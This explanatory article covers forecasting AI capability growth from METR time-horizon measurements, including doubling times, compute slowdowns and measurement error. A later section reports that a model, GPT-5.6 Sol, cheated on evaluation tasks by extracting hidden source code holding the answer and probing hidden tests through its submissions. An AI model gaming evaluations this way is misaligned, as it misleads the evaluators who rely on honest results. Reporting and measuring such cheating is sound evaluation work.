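# Fallback growth rates for AI capability forecasts when scaling slows

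## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do. A widely used trend is the growth of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, by default 50 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They found a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for its o3, from 2025. These times indicate how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to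 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

AI developers expanded their computing power, or compute, very fast over the same years. A forecast that extends beyond that expansion needs a *fallback rate*, the growth rate it switches to once the conditions behind the recent fast trend no longer hold.

The forecaster could extend the recent trend, in which the time horizon has doubled every three to four months among models released since 2024. A more cautious forecast returns to the long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months among models released since 2019. The forecaster could also assume even slower growth, arguing that the seven-month doubling itself resulted from years of fast-growing compute.

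In a 2025 post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the METR paper, "irresponsibly" extended both measured trends to 2030, taking the recent doubling time as four months and the long-run one as seven. AI systems would be able to do a month of software work by the end of 2027 if the four-month doubling time held, or by the end of 2029 with the seven-month one. A month here means 167 working hours, and the work is of the kind a new hire could do without much knowledge of the project.

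The month-long task is a recurring target in this literature, and Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for it. New employees begin to produce economic value after roughly a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month would exceed humans at writing large applications or making new scientific discoveries. Their own forecast is much narrower than Ngo's claim, covering only software and research tasks.

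Jurkovic would not extend either of his lines much past one work-month, because he expected progress to speed up once AI systems automate large parts of AI research. In the other direction, he noted that bottlenecks might slow compute growth around 2030. He guessed that future models would fall closer to the faster line.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) supports a doubling time longer than seven months. It ties growth in the time horizon to growth in compute and uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those assumptions, the one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Newer evidence points to acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its Claude models at about twice its earlier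 pace (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that faster compute growth was not the cause.

### From doubling times to dates

The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double, so a shorter doubling time means faster growth. If the doubling time is D months, the quantity grows over a year by

yearly factor = 2^(12/D)

The number of doublings between a starting value and a target is

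doublings needed = log2(target/start)

and multiplying that number by D gives the waiting time in months.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient starting point. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 14, or 3.8 doublings.

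| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait from 12 to 167 hours | Arrival, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8x | 15 months | spring 2027 |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 27 months | spring 2028 |
| 14 months | 1.8x | 53 months | summer 2030 |

The 14-month row assumes that the long-run growth rate has halved. Halving an exponential's growth rate doubles its doubling time and reduces its yearly growth factor to the square root, in this case from 3.3x to 1.8x. Halving the yearly factor itself, to 1.65x, would imply a doubling time of nearly 17 months.

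These dates are earlier than Jurkovic's, mostly because models advanced between his post and February 2026. Jurkovic also extended fitted lines, whereas the table starts from a single model, which can lie well off the line. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so between 1.3 and 5.1 doublings remain. With a seven-month doubling time, that uncertainty alone puts the wait anywhere from 9 to 35 months, a wider gap than the one between the four-month and seven-month rows. METR has since warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

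The choice of trend matters even over a single year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, describes a forecast of the best horizon at the end of 2026, made when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at about 40. A four-month doubling time over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release would have given nearly 50. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then estimated at 12 hours, and in the same post the forecaster guesses over 100 hours for the end of the year. That is a large revision to base on a measurement with such a wide interval, though the forecaster also cited very precisely specified software tasks on which agents already seemed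 able to do more than 100 hours of work.

Forecasters can use a rate other than the two fitted ones. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days, or about five and a half months, and put month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability four years away. Requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 adds some number of doublings, and each doubling takes longer at a slower rate. Jurkovic accordingly found that the stricter threshold delayed his faster line by a few months and his slower line by around a year.

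A disagreement about what the tasks represent can be converted into time in the same way. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon on real research work inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, about 33 times shorter than an estimate derived from benchmarks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If both horizons grew at the same pace, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months with a four-month doubling time, and by almost three years with a seven-month one. Naam also argues that the real-work horizon is growing more slowly, in which case the lag would keep widening.

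### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running for two months at 30 per cent utilisation perform on the order of 10^24 FLOP, based on the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

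*R&D compute* is a broader measure that includes the compute a company uses for experiments as well as training, but not the compute it uses to serve users. Whitfill and colleagues use this total because better training methods come from experiments. Training compute, R&D compute and a company's total stock of chips can grow at different rates for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute stock was growing by about 2.2x a year, and that leading developers might still raise training compute by 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. A slowdown in chip purchases may therefore take some time to affect training runs.

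*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in methods and data that achieve the same capability with less compute. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines by comparing two training methods. If the old method reaches a given level of performance with compute C and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. With a gain of 3, a result that once took 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 FLOP.

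Some innovations help large runs more than small ones, so their measured gain rises as runs grow, even though nobody has improved the method. If much of the recorded progress comes from this effect, slower growth in compute would slow the recorded progress too. Estimates of the overall rate of progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3x to 60x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5x.

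*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 4x in a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, effective compute grows 14x. Whitfill and colleagues treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute, so in their model better algorithms can make up for less training compute.

Two further terms describe ways to use compute. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. RL usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. All major general-purpose models now go through RL to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. *Inference scaling* improves performance by using more compute each time a model runs, for instance by letting it reason longer before it answers. It can lengthen the time horizon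 without further training, but every run needs the extra compute.

### Two meanings of "scaling slows"

People who predict that scaling will slow may mean either that a one-off boost will run out while compute keeps growing as before, or that compute itself will grow more slowly.

The build-up of RL is the leading candidate for a one-off boost. RL began as a small part of the training budget, so it could grow very fast without adding much to the total. If RL starts at 1 per cent of training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total. A second tenfold increase makes RL about half of all training compute and roughly doubles the original total. A third would multiply that doubled total by more than five. From then on, RL can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

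*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases a forecast on this reasoning. Its author takes the recent doubling time as three and a half months, about 10x a year, and expects growth to slow in 2026 and return fully to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The gains already made would remain. Two years at the faster rate produce nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half on the long-run trend, so models would end up with time horizons roughly ten times longer than they would otherwise have had. On a chart, the trend would return to its old slope but run two years ahead of the old line. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the same pattern but thought the trend would end up less than a year ahead. The LessWrong author would also expect a return to the earlier rate if inference scaling drove the recent gains, as the philosopher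 Toby Ord has argued.

Epoch AI points to *lead time*, the delay between deciding to build compute capacity and using it, as another cause of slower compute growth. A company can rent chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, and investors who want to see returns before they commit more money must wait that much longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that leading developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4x a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to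 maintain that growth.

Compute can keep growing substantially even when its growth slows. Epoch's 2025 projection started from a stock worth about $15 billion at OpenAI. At 2.2x a year, the stock reaches a trillion dollars around 2030. With lengthening lead times, it grows by an average of about 1.5x a year and reaches the same level, about 67 times the starting stock, around 2035. Likewise, if training compute had been growing by 4x a year and its growth rate halved, it would still double every year. After three years, developers would have eight times as much compute as they started with, instead of 64 times.

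The two events call for different fallback rates. When only the RL boost ends, the seven-month doubling time is the natural choice, because it held through years of fast-growing compute. That reason no longer applies once compute growth slows. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. Their result assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI without more compute.

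The events may also come years apart. The LessWrong author expects the RL boost to end by 2027 but compute growth to hold up until about 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. A forecast based on this view changes its doubling time twice, first from about four months to seven and later to something longer.

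## Measuring one model's time horizon

The arrival dates calculated for the one-month horizon start from a single measurement, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The reliability of such an estimate depends on the tasks, the figures for how long they take humans, and the curve METR fits to the results.

### Tasks, human times and model runs

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. In examples from Kwa and colleagues, picking out the shell script among four files takes a person three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files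 of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it 30 times faster, takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data and describes about four human attempts per task as typical. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

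METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks before running the model six to eight times on each task in the suite. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR uses automatic checks and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescores those runs before calculating the time horizon.

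### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 per cent success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

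Tasks in the same family are similar, so a model that is good at one will often be good at the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which limits how much one kind of problem can affect the result.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

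At 80 per cent, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5 originally had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 10.7. So 4^(1/β) = 10.7, and β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. With that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third, and the model would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. Earlier models had steeper curves. Kwa and colleagues found 50 per cent horizons only four to six times as long as the 80 per cent ones, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

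The formula also gives Opus 4.5 a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds, but that number means very little. In a METR post on the limits of the measure, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2 per cent of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero.

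A 50 per cent horizon is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Such a model will therefore often either succeed every time or fail every time at a given two-hour task, so repeating a failed attempt may not help.

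METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve on each draw. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the resulting horizons. Opus 4.5's original interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the post on limits says its author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but treats the human times and the shape of the curve as given.

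A model's measured horizon depends on the task suite. When METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320, with a much narrower interval of 170 to 729. A forecaster who compares two models should take both values from the same suite.

### METR's review of its own modelling

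In March 2026 METR published a staff member's review of how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. The review followed the discovery of an error in METR's fitting procedure. A regularisation term, which penalised steep slopes, had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it on 3 March cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Even without the penalty, the logistic curve is also too sensitive to careless failures on very short tasks, because a steep curve implies near-certain success on them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises a strong model's 50 per cent horizon and lowers its 80 per cent horizon. The reviewer demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Other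 reasonable curves reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and increased their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

The review also tested which curve best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, ahead of METR's own method. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on a broader set of tests, then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. They found that AI systems have hardly more trouble with half-hour tasks than with two-minute ones. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

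The human task times also contain errors. According to the review, about 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, so METR probably overstates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of the effect, the reviewer added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the fitted horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction reduced the horizons of leading models by roughly 30 per cent, but the reviewer could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. A cruder check, which treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

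About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50 per cent horizon by no more than 10 per cent for most models, but Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. A handful of tasks can therefore shift a leading model's horizon by several hours. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, which counts against the obvious explanation that Opus 4.6 was trained on published solutions. The reviewer found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and noted that it is especially good at optimisation problems of this type.

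| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the reviewer still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the changes lower the estimate. A forecast that starts from 12 hours uses a value near the top of the reasonable central estimates. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead adds about 1.2 doublings, which delays the forecast date by eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or by nearly five months if it is four.

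### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR has measured human completion times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails, but Lee points out that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. With few failures on the longest tasks, the data give a lower bound on the horizon but barely constrain how high it could be.

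In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It attached its warning about values above 16 hours the same day. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that the result prompted talk on social media of AI "taking off". However, the interval lies entirely within that of Opus 4.6. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because all the models face the same tasks, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead remains very uncertain.

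Cheating caused an even larger problem a month later. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

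| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval without them is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest central estimate is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 32 months of progress with a seven-month doubling time.

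METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but forecasters cannot use it to test whether the trend has continued, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it.

In November 2026, METR released longer tasks and a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially on the updated plot. New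 forecasts should start from this plot because the Time Horizon 1.1 chart ends with Mythos Preview. They should not simply add the new values to the old series, because the previous change of suite substantially moved the horizons of individual models.

### Criticism of the tasks and the human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He considers many of the tasks contrived, citing METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program must be able to score every answer, so the tasks leave little room for value judgements. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes.

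Kwa and colleagues at METR agree that their tasks are cleaner than real work, and they tried to measure how much this matters. They rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, and they found no plateau on the messier ones. In follow-up work, METR judged the AI's output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and the AI scored substantially lower.

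Those results support Witkin more on the level of the horizon than on its growth. A 12-hour horizon is poor evidence that a company can hand a model a day and a half of ordinary work. Horizons also vary by field. METR has found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Naam makes a similar argument from records of real work inside AI companies. Growth is harder to settle because even the messier tasks in the 2025 test had automatic scoring.

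The November 2026 update addresses part of the objection with more open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain some of this gap, since it works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the weak results.

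Witkin's other main objection is that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers to time the tasks. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, but 249 of them were on tasks of a few seconds. On the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. METR discards the failures because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The post on limits concedes that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, since an unsuccessful attempt lasting several hours is some evidence that the task takes even longer. The choice of testers could make tasks look longer, because top engineers at AI companies would finish faster. Timing those engineers instead would shorten the measured length of every task and every model's horizon.

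Familiarity with a project makes a larger difference than either. METR gave contractors a small set of problems from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain the code. The AI models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work by someone who already knows the code.

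Shashwat Goel, another critic, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. Most of the leading models of 2025 had horizons in that range, so their ranking depended on very few problems. The post on limits partly agreed. It said a small suite had been adequate at first, because METR preferred good tasks to many tasks, but the shortage of tasks above two hours was becoming a problem. The January 2026 expansion of the suite lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which arrived within weeks.

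The METR authors' broader defence is that they never relied on the exact horizon of any one model. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate changes little. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has observed that this defence is weaker for recent models. Most of the long tasks have only estimated human times, and it is mostly the newest models that can solve them. If METR's estimates are consistently too high or too low, the error affects the latest horizons much more than the earlier ones, and could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

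## Estimating the doubling time from a series of models

METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from its slope. Errors in the long tasks distort the slope most when the line covers only a year or two of releases.

### From a line to a doubling time

The equation of the line is

log2(h) = a + b × d

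where h is a model's 50 per cent horizon, d is its release date in days, and b is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues use ordinary least squares, which chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Writing y for log2(h) and putting a bar over averages, the slope is

b = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

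Four leading models from 2025 make a small worked example, using METR's January 2026 values:

| Model | Days after 24 February 2025 | Horizon in minutes | log2(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 |

The slope is 0.0083 doublings per day, so the doubling time is about 120 days. Models far from the average date have the most influence on the slope. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time becomes 158 days.

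Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days. A bootstrap with 10,000 draws gave a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The result barely changed when they weighted the tasks or models differently. The 80 per cent horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

That interval is much narrower than the intervals for single models because all the models face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. Multiplying all the horizons by a constant c adds log2(c) to every point and does not change the slope b.

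Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the doubling time estimated from the full series. According to METR's post on the limits of the measure, the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the series would contain one doubling too many out of 13, and the measured doubling time would be about 8 per cent too short.

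*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the final result. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts as evidence of a task's length raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Stronger people finish sooner, so this would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

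### METR's estimates on two task suites

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its old suite of 170 tasks and its new suite of 228, with 95 per cent intervals for some of these estimates.

| Models in the fit | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

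The starting date affects the estimated doubling time most. On the new suite, a trend fitted from 2024 onward has a doubling time less than half as long as one fitted from 2019 onward.

The change of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time, because it lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. Between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5 of August 2025, the horizon grew by 4.7 doublings on the old task suite and 5.9 on the new one, which shortens the implied doubling time from 188 days to 148.

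The new since-2023 estimate of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions against reading much into this, because the interval describes the results that an entirely different set of tasks might give, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks, some of which METR revised. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, but another change of tasks, such as the one Kinniment and colleagues made in November 2026, could move the estimate again.

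The set of models also differs. METR had measured 33 models on the old suite, 17 of which were state of the art when released. It re-estimated only 14 of them on the new suite, including 11 that had been state of the art. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available, and some because they were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 197-day figure combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. This probably has little effect on the estimate, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had failed almost every task in the old suite longer than a minute, and all the added tasks come from the same collection of longer tasks. The full-series doubling time barely changed, from 196 to 197 days, but GPT-4's horizon is now lower and GPT-5's is higher, so the points bend upwards more and fit a straight line slightly less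 well.

These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the faulty penalty term tended to lengthen the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which made growth look faster than it was. The effect on the doubling time is small. If the correction lowered the newest horizons by 20 per cent and left those from early 2024 unchanged, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

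Later press reports often give a doubling time of four months, as Newsroom America did in November 2026. That is closer to METR's estimate for the period since 2023 than to the 89-day estimate for the period since 2024.

### How short windows magnify errors

Over a short window, an error in one model's horizon can noticeably change the estimated doubling time. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. If METR's value for Opus 4.5 was 1.5 times too high, the true horizon was 213 minutes, which gives only 1.8 doublings, or one every 149 days.

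The same error matters less when the starting model is older:

| Starting model | Horizon | Days to Opus 4.5 | Doubling time | If Opus 4.5's value is 1.5x too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2,475 | 187 days | 196 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 986 | 151 days | 166 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 749 | 116 days | 127 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 minutes | 560 | 93 days | 103 days |
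| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 273 | 113 days | 149 days |

The error lengthens the doubling time by 5 per cent over the longest window and by 32 per cent over the shortest. The choice of starting point can also matter on its own. The two GPT-4 versions in the table have almost identical horizons but were released eight months apart, so starting from the later one shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116.

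A regression on many models reduces this problem but does not remove it. If releases are evenly spaced and their errors independent, the standard error of the slope is proportional to 1/(W√n), where W is the length of the window and n the number of models. Halving the window usually halves the number of models as well, which raises the standard error by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

The latest horizon could quite plausibly be off by a factor of 1.5. METR's correction for noise in the task lengths implies that the horizons of leading models were about 1.4 times too high. The correction hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it flattens the most recent part of the trend.

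The short window is also why Tom Cunningham is concerned that METR's estimated times for long tasks could distort the growth measured in 2025. A twofold error in the length of the longest tasks adds or removes up to one doubling, which is a small share of the 13 doublings since GPT-2 but a large share of the 2.4 measured during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of the 14 one-to-four-hour tasks in the original suite were public, so a developer could improve its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

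Kwa and colleagues' test on another benchmark shows how much such errors can change an estimated doubling time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for which annotators guessed how long a fix would take an engineer familiar with the code. Based on those guesses, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators seem to have badly underestimated the easy problems. When METR paid people to attempt four problems estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 33 minutes on average. Underestimating easy problems lowers the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones, so growth looks faster. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both from 2024, the horizon doubled 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

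The 2026 models make the latest part of the trend even less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, the published horizon for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of around two months, while its horizon on METR's private tasks alone implies roughly four and a half months. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

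Ordinary least squares also needs a single value for each model, and METR has no reliable one for Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting Sol's cheating runs as failures implies no growth since Opus 4.6, but leaving them out implies 2.6 doublings.

### The evidence for a break around 2024

Kwa and colleagues at METR noticed signs of faster growth before they published the original paper. In exploratory work, they found a doubling about every six months across models from 2023 and 2024, and about every three months using only the 2024 models. They considered this too fragile for a forecast. To extend the series back to GPT-2, they created the set of very short tasks.

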